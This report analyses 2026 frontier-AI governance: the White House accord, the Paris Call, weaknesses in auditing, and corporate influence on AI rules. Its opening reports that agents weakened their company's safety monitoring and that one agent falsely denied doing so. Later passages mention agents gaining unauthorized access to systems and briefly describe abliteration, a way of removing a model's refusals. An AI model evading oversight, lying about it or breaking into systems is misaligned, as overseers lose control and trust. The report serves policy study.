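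By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. ABC News reported that on 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. An audit of the company's monitoring might reveal such a failure, which a test of hacking ability would not.

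Most of these disclosures were voluntary, and some came months after the event. They are also a poor basis for comparing companies. A developer that publishes 19 cases can look more dangerous than a rival that had 50 and published none. Even two honest companies could report very different totals if one counted every blocked attempt and the other counted only successful break-ins.

Politicians nevertheless responded quickly. On 4 August White House officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss government reviews of new models. The meeting followed several incidents in which models seemingly went rogue, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). A month later, the sponsors of state laws on frontier AI called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State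 Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 22 political leaders endorsed. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they called on companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. The leaders pointed to AI systems that had recently been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", as quoted in Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

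That is unusually direct evidence of what prompted an official text. The demand for incident reports was already in the Hiroshima code, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, but accidents made it urgent in 2026. The companies had disclosed several of these accidents themselves.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The name reflects an executive order from the same day that requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All six companies had already made the Seoul commitments.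 Microsoft and Amazon had also made them but did not sign the accord.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, which describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. The accord mentions hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter technical systems in unintended ways.
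2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The National Law Review points out that banks and public companies have long used much the same arrangement. So the accord's structure probably comes more from ordinary corporate compliance than from anything an AI company invented. Its first layer is more specific to AI, and the passage about entering technical systems closely matches what the companies' agents had been doing that summer.

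At least on paper, the accord's six signatories can no longer choose to involve no outsiders at all, as the Seoul commitments allow. However, the accord creates no penalties, assigns no agency to check compliance and sets up no certification system. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

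The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and promised to follow the steps whether or not that happens. Legislators could use the accord as a starting point, as California did with safety frameworks, but they would have to supply most of the detail.

### What the auditors would check, and against what

Under the accord, auditors assess whether controls are working as intended, but not whether they are good enough. A company that monitors only 5% of its agents' sessions could therefore pass if the monitor reliably covers that 5%. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own criteria and compare the company with regulations and industry best practice, so an auditor could report that 5% is too little.

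The accord does not define an independent auditor. Each company may choose and pay its own, and the accord sets no rules on auditors' qualifications, their methods or what their reports must contain. Two signatories could both announce that they had been audited even if their auditors examined entirely different things. California passed two laws regulating AI auditors in the same month, but the accord does not adopt their rules. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they may end up setting the criteria for their own audits.

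The results may also stay private, because the accord does not require companies to publish audit reports or send them to the government. Nor does it specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. The committee could accept management's plan to fix the problem in a year and let a release go ahead. The National Law Review still considers the committee significant, because directors can weigh a risk that managers have a financial reason to play down.

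A company that breaks its promise might face the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against businesses that deceive consumers and has long treated some broken public promises as deception. In 2014, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear. If an AI company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. But it would struggle to show that a company had deceived anyone by hiring a lenient auditor, because the accord sets no standard for auditors to meet.

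The threat of FTC action is limited because, for a first deception of this kind, the agency usually obtains an order against the company and can seek fines only if the company breaks it. The President who signed the accord also chooses the FTC's chair. State attorneys general may be more willing to sue, as California's was in accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

### The deadlines agreed in December

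The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories (SpaceX attended for xAI). CNA (2026) reported the dates that the White House announced:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

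Oddly, companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. This could work if the auditors help to write the standards, but then they would be judging their own advice. Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor, agree on access to confidential systems and sign a contract. Companies that already work with outside evaluators may extend those arrangements.

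Deadlines can matter without penalties, as the one set in Seoul did. The White House has at least set the dates in public and met the companies to discuss them. It is also easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor if it names the firm. If a signatory has not hired one by January and feels obliged to explain why, that will be better evidence of a norm than the signatures.

### The Paris Call

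President Macron chaired the Paris meeting on 9 November, and some participants joined by video. The meeting followed up on discussions between leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian. About 50 people took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI and the US Treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The United States did not sign the resulting text.

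Two published versions of the Paris declaration list different participants. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published a day earlier, omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI.

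Late endorsements probably explain the extra governments, since the list was still changing, according to the Canadian page. They do not explain why Sakana AI is missing from the later version. The Canadian text also omits "verification", which the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include among the areas that need immediate results. Canada may have published an earlier draft.

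The Canadian page also lists four civil society endorsements, including Yoshua Bengio's for his organisation LawZero and Henry Papadatos's for SaferAI. Both men contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so its ideas could have reached Paris through them, but the Call does not use the paper's assurance levels or its definition of an audit.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that China, Google and Meta were also absent. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Unlike the Seoul and New Delhi summits, the Paris meeting produced a single text for governments and companies. The shared text looks more like a joint agreement, but it is not always clear who "we" refers to in its promises.

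All signatories to the Call commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with third-party evaluation. This commitment means little in a country that has no such standards. The commitment for developers is much looser. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could read this as permission to carry on as before.

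The Call's promise about common formats is clearer. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and results. This would help readers of system cards, who often cannot tell whether two companies ran the same test. However, the Call does not specify the format, who will run the repository or when it will open.

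Its section on early warning opens with a commitment to share information and report incidents, but the details are tentative. Signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents consistently, sharing timely information about serious ones and exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The section is right to cover "AI control incidents" and signs that serious harm may follow. The attack on Hugging Face would fit that description, but it did not trigger SB 53's reporting rules.

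In one of the Call's firmest promises, developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. A company must be able to stop a model, but the Call does not set conditions under which it must do so, so this does not restore the promise that Anthropic dropped in February. The commitment also does not cover copies that other people have downloaded. For those, developers only acknowledge the risk that users will remove safeguards, for example through abliteration, which disables the part of a model's internal processing that makes it refuse requests.

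Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the declaration's contents, but that such promises had failed before and would fail again unless regulators followed up on them.

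### The two texts compared

| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Nine, without the United States or China |
| Companies | Six, all American | Nine or ten, most of them based outside the United States or smaller than the accord's signatories |
| Outside assessment | Every company uses an auditor or evaluator | Companies support evaluators "where appropriate" |
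| What outsiders assess | Whether the company's controls work | Mainly models |
| Publication | No requirement | Non-sensitive findings in a common format |
| Incidents | Internal reports to a board committee | Shared definitions and warnings, in principle |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Companies can stop models they control |
| Internal oversight | Dedicated team and independent board committee | Clear responsibilities, resources and independent oversight |
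| Timetable | December 2026 and January 2027 | None |

The accord is firmer than the Paris Call about what happens inside a company but less ambitious about what outsiders learn. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to both. If they publish their auditors' findings in the common format they agreed to in Paris, they will go further than either text alone requires. Google and Meta could complete a full audit under the accord without the public learning more than that it took place.

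The Call also softened some of the September demands it cites. In September, the leaders who endorsed the Call for Control wanted mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when models cross certain thresholds. In Paris, mandatory testing became evaluation "where appropriate", and the proposed institution became a possible "cooperation mechanism". The governments of Canada, Finland and Norway took part in both efforts and accepted the weaker terms. In return they got signatures from companies, and from France and Britain, neither of which had endorsed the September text at its launch.

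### Plans that are not yet agreements

The UN institution remains a proposal. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea, but Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has separately discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders.

There are also plans for an industry standards authority, which could write the common standard that the accord lacks and spare each company from negotiating its own with an auditor. Its credibility would depend on who controlled it. If the companies controlled it, they would both set the standard and pay the auditors who check compliance.

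The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December are further along, since a text exists. Companies helped draft it, but reports differ on whether any signed. A company that helped draft the principles but did not sign them can praise them without having promised to follow them.

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants a broader agreement that year, for which it has proposed a Manchester Compact. According to *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), the prime minister told the Paris meeting that AI would top the G20 agenda and that Britain would try to advance international AI standards. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two governments whose absence most limits the Paris Call. But it normally works by consensus, so either could block terms on outside audits or incident reports that the nine governments in Paris accepted.

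## How far companies shape the rules that bind them

The six companies that signed the White House accord will help develop the standards for their own audits. Companies have this kind of influence over many rules, mainly because they know more about frontier AI than governments do. But their influence has limits. In 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, and the G20 endorsed principles that left out the international testing forum OpenAI had proposed.

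### How companies influence rules

A company can shape a rule by writing its first draft. Officials who begin with an existing text mostly discuss changes to it, so the company settles many questions that nobody raises later. The draft ISO standard on content provenance, for example, began as the C2PA coalition's specification.

Companies also help fund experts who work for lawmakers. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI specialists in Senate offices through a fellowship at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Even if no fellow ever favours a sponsor, the arrangement makes Congress depend on companies for expertise it could pay for itself.

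Rival companies can use joint bodies to agree on a position. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Ee and O'Brien quote one of its aims, which was to "enable independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety". The Forum also identifies best practices, which can acquire legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the Forum is an obvious place for the largest companies to reach that consensus.

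The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei, Ezell and colleagues cite in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024).

Some people move from companies into government. Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, before he became President Trump's science adviser in 2025. He has since promoted light regulation at home and abroad. But he had done the same in Trump's first term, before he worked at Scale, so the job probably doesn't explain his views. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* points out that others move from government into companies. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025.

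Companies also control much of the information that regulators need. The Australian government, for example, learned of OpenAI's Medicare breach only months later. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that regulators will fall further behind, because people learn to evaluate frontier models by building them. They compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee.

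Companies do not seem to use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

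The study covers only what people submitted publicly, so it can't show what companies told officials in private or whose comments changed the final rules. Tran and her co-authors review earlier research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on federal rules in general, so a company may not need to cite much evidence to get the rules it wants.

### Whether companies should lead

One argument for letting companies lead is that they act faster than legislators. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and the first law to require such frameworks took effect more than two years later. By then a dozen companies had published one, so legislators knew the requirement was feasible. Companies also have the technical knowledge to design effective tests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central government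 regulator would have its own problems, since regulated firms often find subtle ways to shape the rules.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September 2026 that companies should take responsibility for safety and that governments should regulate only "practical and actual harm". OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so even his standard would have justified some new rules.

One objection is that companies set weak baselines. If legislators only require what companies already do, the companies have little reason to improve. Another is that the resulting rules favour large firms, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. This second objection is weaker for laws such as SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to large companies. It is stronger for the White House testing framework, which is unpublished and which large companies read but most open-source developers did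 not.

Critics also worry about the loss of public authority. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on the future of European AI policy, and they strongly disagreed that the policy should keep relying on industry self-regulation. When asked about the most important gaps in the EU's approach, 55% chose the concentration of power in the largest American AI companies, the most common answer.

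Companies' knowledge is a good reason to let them propose how to test a model, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much danger the public should accept, because that is not a technical question.

### What would count as regulatory capture

Wei and his co-authors define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a company has not captured regulators if it lobbies successfully for a rule that serves the public interest, or if it benefits from a mistake officials made on their own.

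In the classic theory of regulatory capture, established companies support strict rules to keep out newcomers. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts instead feared weak rules or none at all, and most thought that American AI policy had not yet been captured. But they named 14 different goals for regulation, so they would probably disagree about which outcomes go against the public interest.

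*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. That is a reason to look for capture, but it doesn't establish that it has happened. A convincing case would need a record of what a company asked for, a change that followed, and signs that officials would not otherwise have made it. It would also need to show that the change left the public worse off.

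In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, according to the abstract on a Social Science Research Council site. The most common were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing law. The count is good evidence that companies try hard to influence policy, but it can't establish what the rules would have been otherwise.

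### The defeat of SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic sent a letter that July asking for changes. In August Wiener dropped plans for a new state agency and for broad powers to sue companies before their models had caused any harm, both of which Anthropic had objected to. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

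The amendments are the best evidence of company influence, because Anthropic's letter asked for changes that Wiener soon made. It is debatable whether they hurt the public, since they made the bill harder to enforce but may also have won it votes.

The cause of the veto is harder to identify. Companies lobbied for it, but some academics and members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models, so this objection probably wasn't decisive. SB 53 is much milder, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to him. Companies had complained about that burden, but a governor whose state depends heavily on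 the technology industry might have worried about it anyway.

### Lobbying over the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice gave companies an unusual opportunity to shape the rules that bind them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators added rules on general-purpose AI late in the drafting of the AI Act and left them vague, so much of their practical meaning depended on the Code. The paper concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code.

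Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, complained in April 2025 that developers had privileged access. Most civil society groups had no workshops like the developers' and had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. Senior executives at Google and Meta had also publicly criticised the drafts.

Some changes suited the companies. The third draft no longer required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination and only suggested that they consider it. The timing is consistent with lobbying, but it doesn't show who asked for the change or why the experts agreed to it. Companies also lost some arguments, including the one over outside evaluation. If they had controlled the drafting, Meta would have had less reason to refuse to sign.

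### Evidence from the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies faced public anger and the prospect of stricter regulation. In 1988 their trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accident prevention and other subjects, and required all its members to take part. But at first no outsider had to verify that members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

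Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of the Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They estimated how much toxic pollution each plant should release given its size and type of business, then tracked whether it released more or less. Companies with worse records were more likely to join. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and some of the results suggest that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

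Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found more mixed results. Plants belonging to Responsible Care members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable non-member plants, but the programme reduced the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. This may be because an explosion is very expensive for the company, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

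An AI developer has its own reasons to stop an agent from deleting customers' files, but a biological attack would mostly harm other people. Voluntary promises are therefore likely to work better at preventing deleted files than at preventing biological attacks.

Only a dozen or so companies build frontier models, so a government could watch each of them far more closely than thousands of chemical plants. However, researchers could measure the effect of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, only because federal law made members and non-members report their toxic releases in the same way. AI developers have no equivalent duty to report comparable safety data, so a similar failure of a voluntary AI safety program could go unnoticed.

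### Microsoft's campaign for cyber norms

Microsoft tried to change how governments behave. In 2017 its president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" in which states would promise not to attack civilian computer systems in peacetime. He also wanted them to report software flaws to the companies concerned instead of saving them for future attacks. In April 2018 Microsoft and more than 30 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising not to help governments attack innocent people and businesses.

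In November 2018 President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which Microsoft had helped to promote. (It is separate from the 2026 Paris Call on AI.) More than 50 governments and hundreds of companies and other organisations endorsed its nine principles. The United States, China and Russia did not at first, but the United States joined in 2021.

Microsoft got diplomats to discuss its concerns, but it did not get a treaty. A group of government experts at the UN had agreed on several similar norms by 2015, so Microsoft did not invent the underlying ones. The Paris Call also included expectations for companies, such as making their products more secure and not hacking back when attacked.

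Like Microsoft, AI companies can expect help from middle-sized powers, as the 2026 Paris Call suggests, and difficulty with the largest ones. But they have one advantage over Microsoft, because a safety framework mainly restricts companies, whereas governments were reluctant to give up their own cyberweapons. That advantage disappears when a company tries to limit what a government does with AI.

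### The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits

Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses" in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

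On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would restrict defence contractors' use of its products, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, and the second treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, with opposite results.

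| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government by 2–1, 25 September |
| Reason for the designation | Unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | Failed contract talks, not Anthropic's speech |
| Security risk | No greater than with other AI models | Sufficient, because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory update it |

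The D.C. Circuit read the second law as not requiring the government to show that a company acted maliciously (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of malice (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. Axios expected the government to appeal in the California case (2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

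The America First Policy Institute, which supports the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. People who don't want companies to write public rules should take this argument seriously, even if they like Anthropic's limits.

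But Anthropic's limits were only terms in a contract. The California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic also accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and repeatedly offered to help it switch. The remaining dispute is whether the government may also punish a company for insisting on its terms.

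Even if Anthropic ultimately won its case, its limits would not become a norm. Since January the Pentagon has required an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts, and Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Those limits do have some support inside rival companies, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

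### The Carolina Principles

Governments can also decide which of the companies' proposals to take up. At the G7 lunch in Évian in June 2026, Sam Altman called for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing". Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led coalition to shape international rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Five days earlier, the American government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models.

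On 2 September, G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina endorsed an American text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). It asks governments to apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate, to limit new regulation to problems those rules can't address, and to consider the cost of delaying useful technology. It also promotes voluntary, industry-led standards and calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing technology. The published text has no clause against creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although Business Standard reports that it urges countries not to create them. China and Russia also endorsed the principles, which G20 leaders are due to consider in Florida in December.

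Business Standard called the outcome a win for Silicon Valley, and Outlook Business' *US Pushes G20 To Hold Back On New AI Regulation* said the American approach broadly reflected the interests of large AI companies. Yet InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reported that Altman and Hassabis had again raised the need for international standards and oversight around the time of the meeting. The principles create no testing forum or coalition and offer only voluntary cooperation and "engagement in international discussions". President Trump took the same position at the UN later that month.

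Companies got the light regulation that the American government also wanted, but not the international oversight that the government opposed. When a company and a government want the same thing, it is hard to tell how much the company's lobbying mattered. Their disagreements better show how much influence companies have, and in 2026 the American government usually prevailed in them.

### Who is missing from the drafting

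Smaller states often see a text only after its main terms are settled. The G7 had already written the Hiroshima code when Japan launched a Friends Group in May 2024, through which 49 countries and regions supported the process. They could endorse or promote the code. Hosting a meeting gives a country more influence, as India's choice of subjects in New Delhi suggests, but few small states can afford to host a global summit. In Évian, France invited executives from smaller AI companies, including India's Sarvam AI, Japan's Sakana AI and Italy's Domyn. This made the companies present more diverse but gave no vote to countries outside the G7.

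Members of the public can comment on American rules, but Tran and colleagues left out more than 8,000 short submissions from individuals because earlier research suggested that such comments seldom contained much substance. In another study they cite, former environmental regulators particularly valued data and technical recommendations, which most individuals cannot supply. The opportunity to comment therefore gives the public less influence than it seems to. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for research and more technical expertise in government and civil society, so that officials can get advice from sources other than companies.

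Money can also compromise the experts who are supposed to provide an alternative. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy because some of its authors had not disclosed their ties to industry. Disclosure is an easy remedy, but it doesn't create independent experts where there are too few.

Rules written with closed models in mind may require developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, to do things they cannot do, such as shutting down copies on other people's computers. Open-weight developers objected to such a requirement in SB 1047, and Wiener limited it to copies under the developer's control. The 2026 Paris Call contains the same limit, and its signatories include Hugging Face, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which all publish open-weight models. No Chinese developer signed it, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot,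 which publish some of the most capable open-weight models, never joined the Seoul commitments either.
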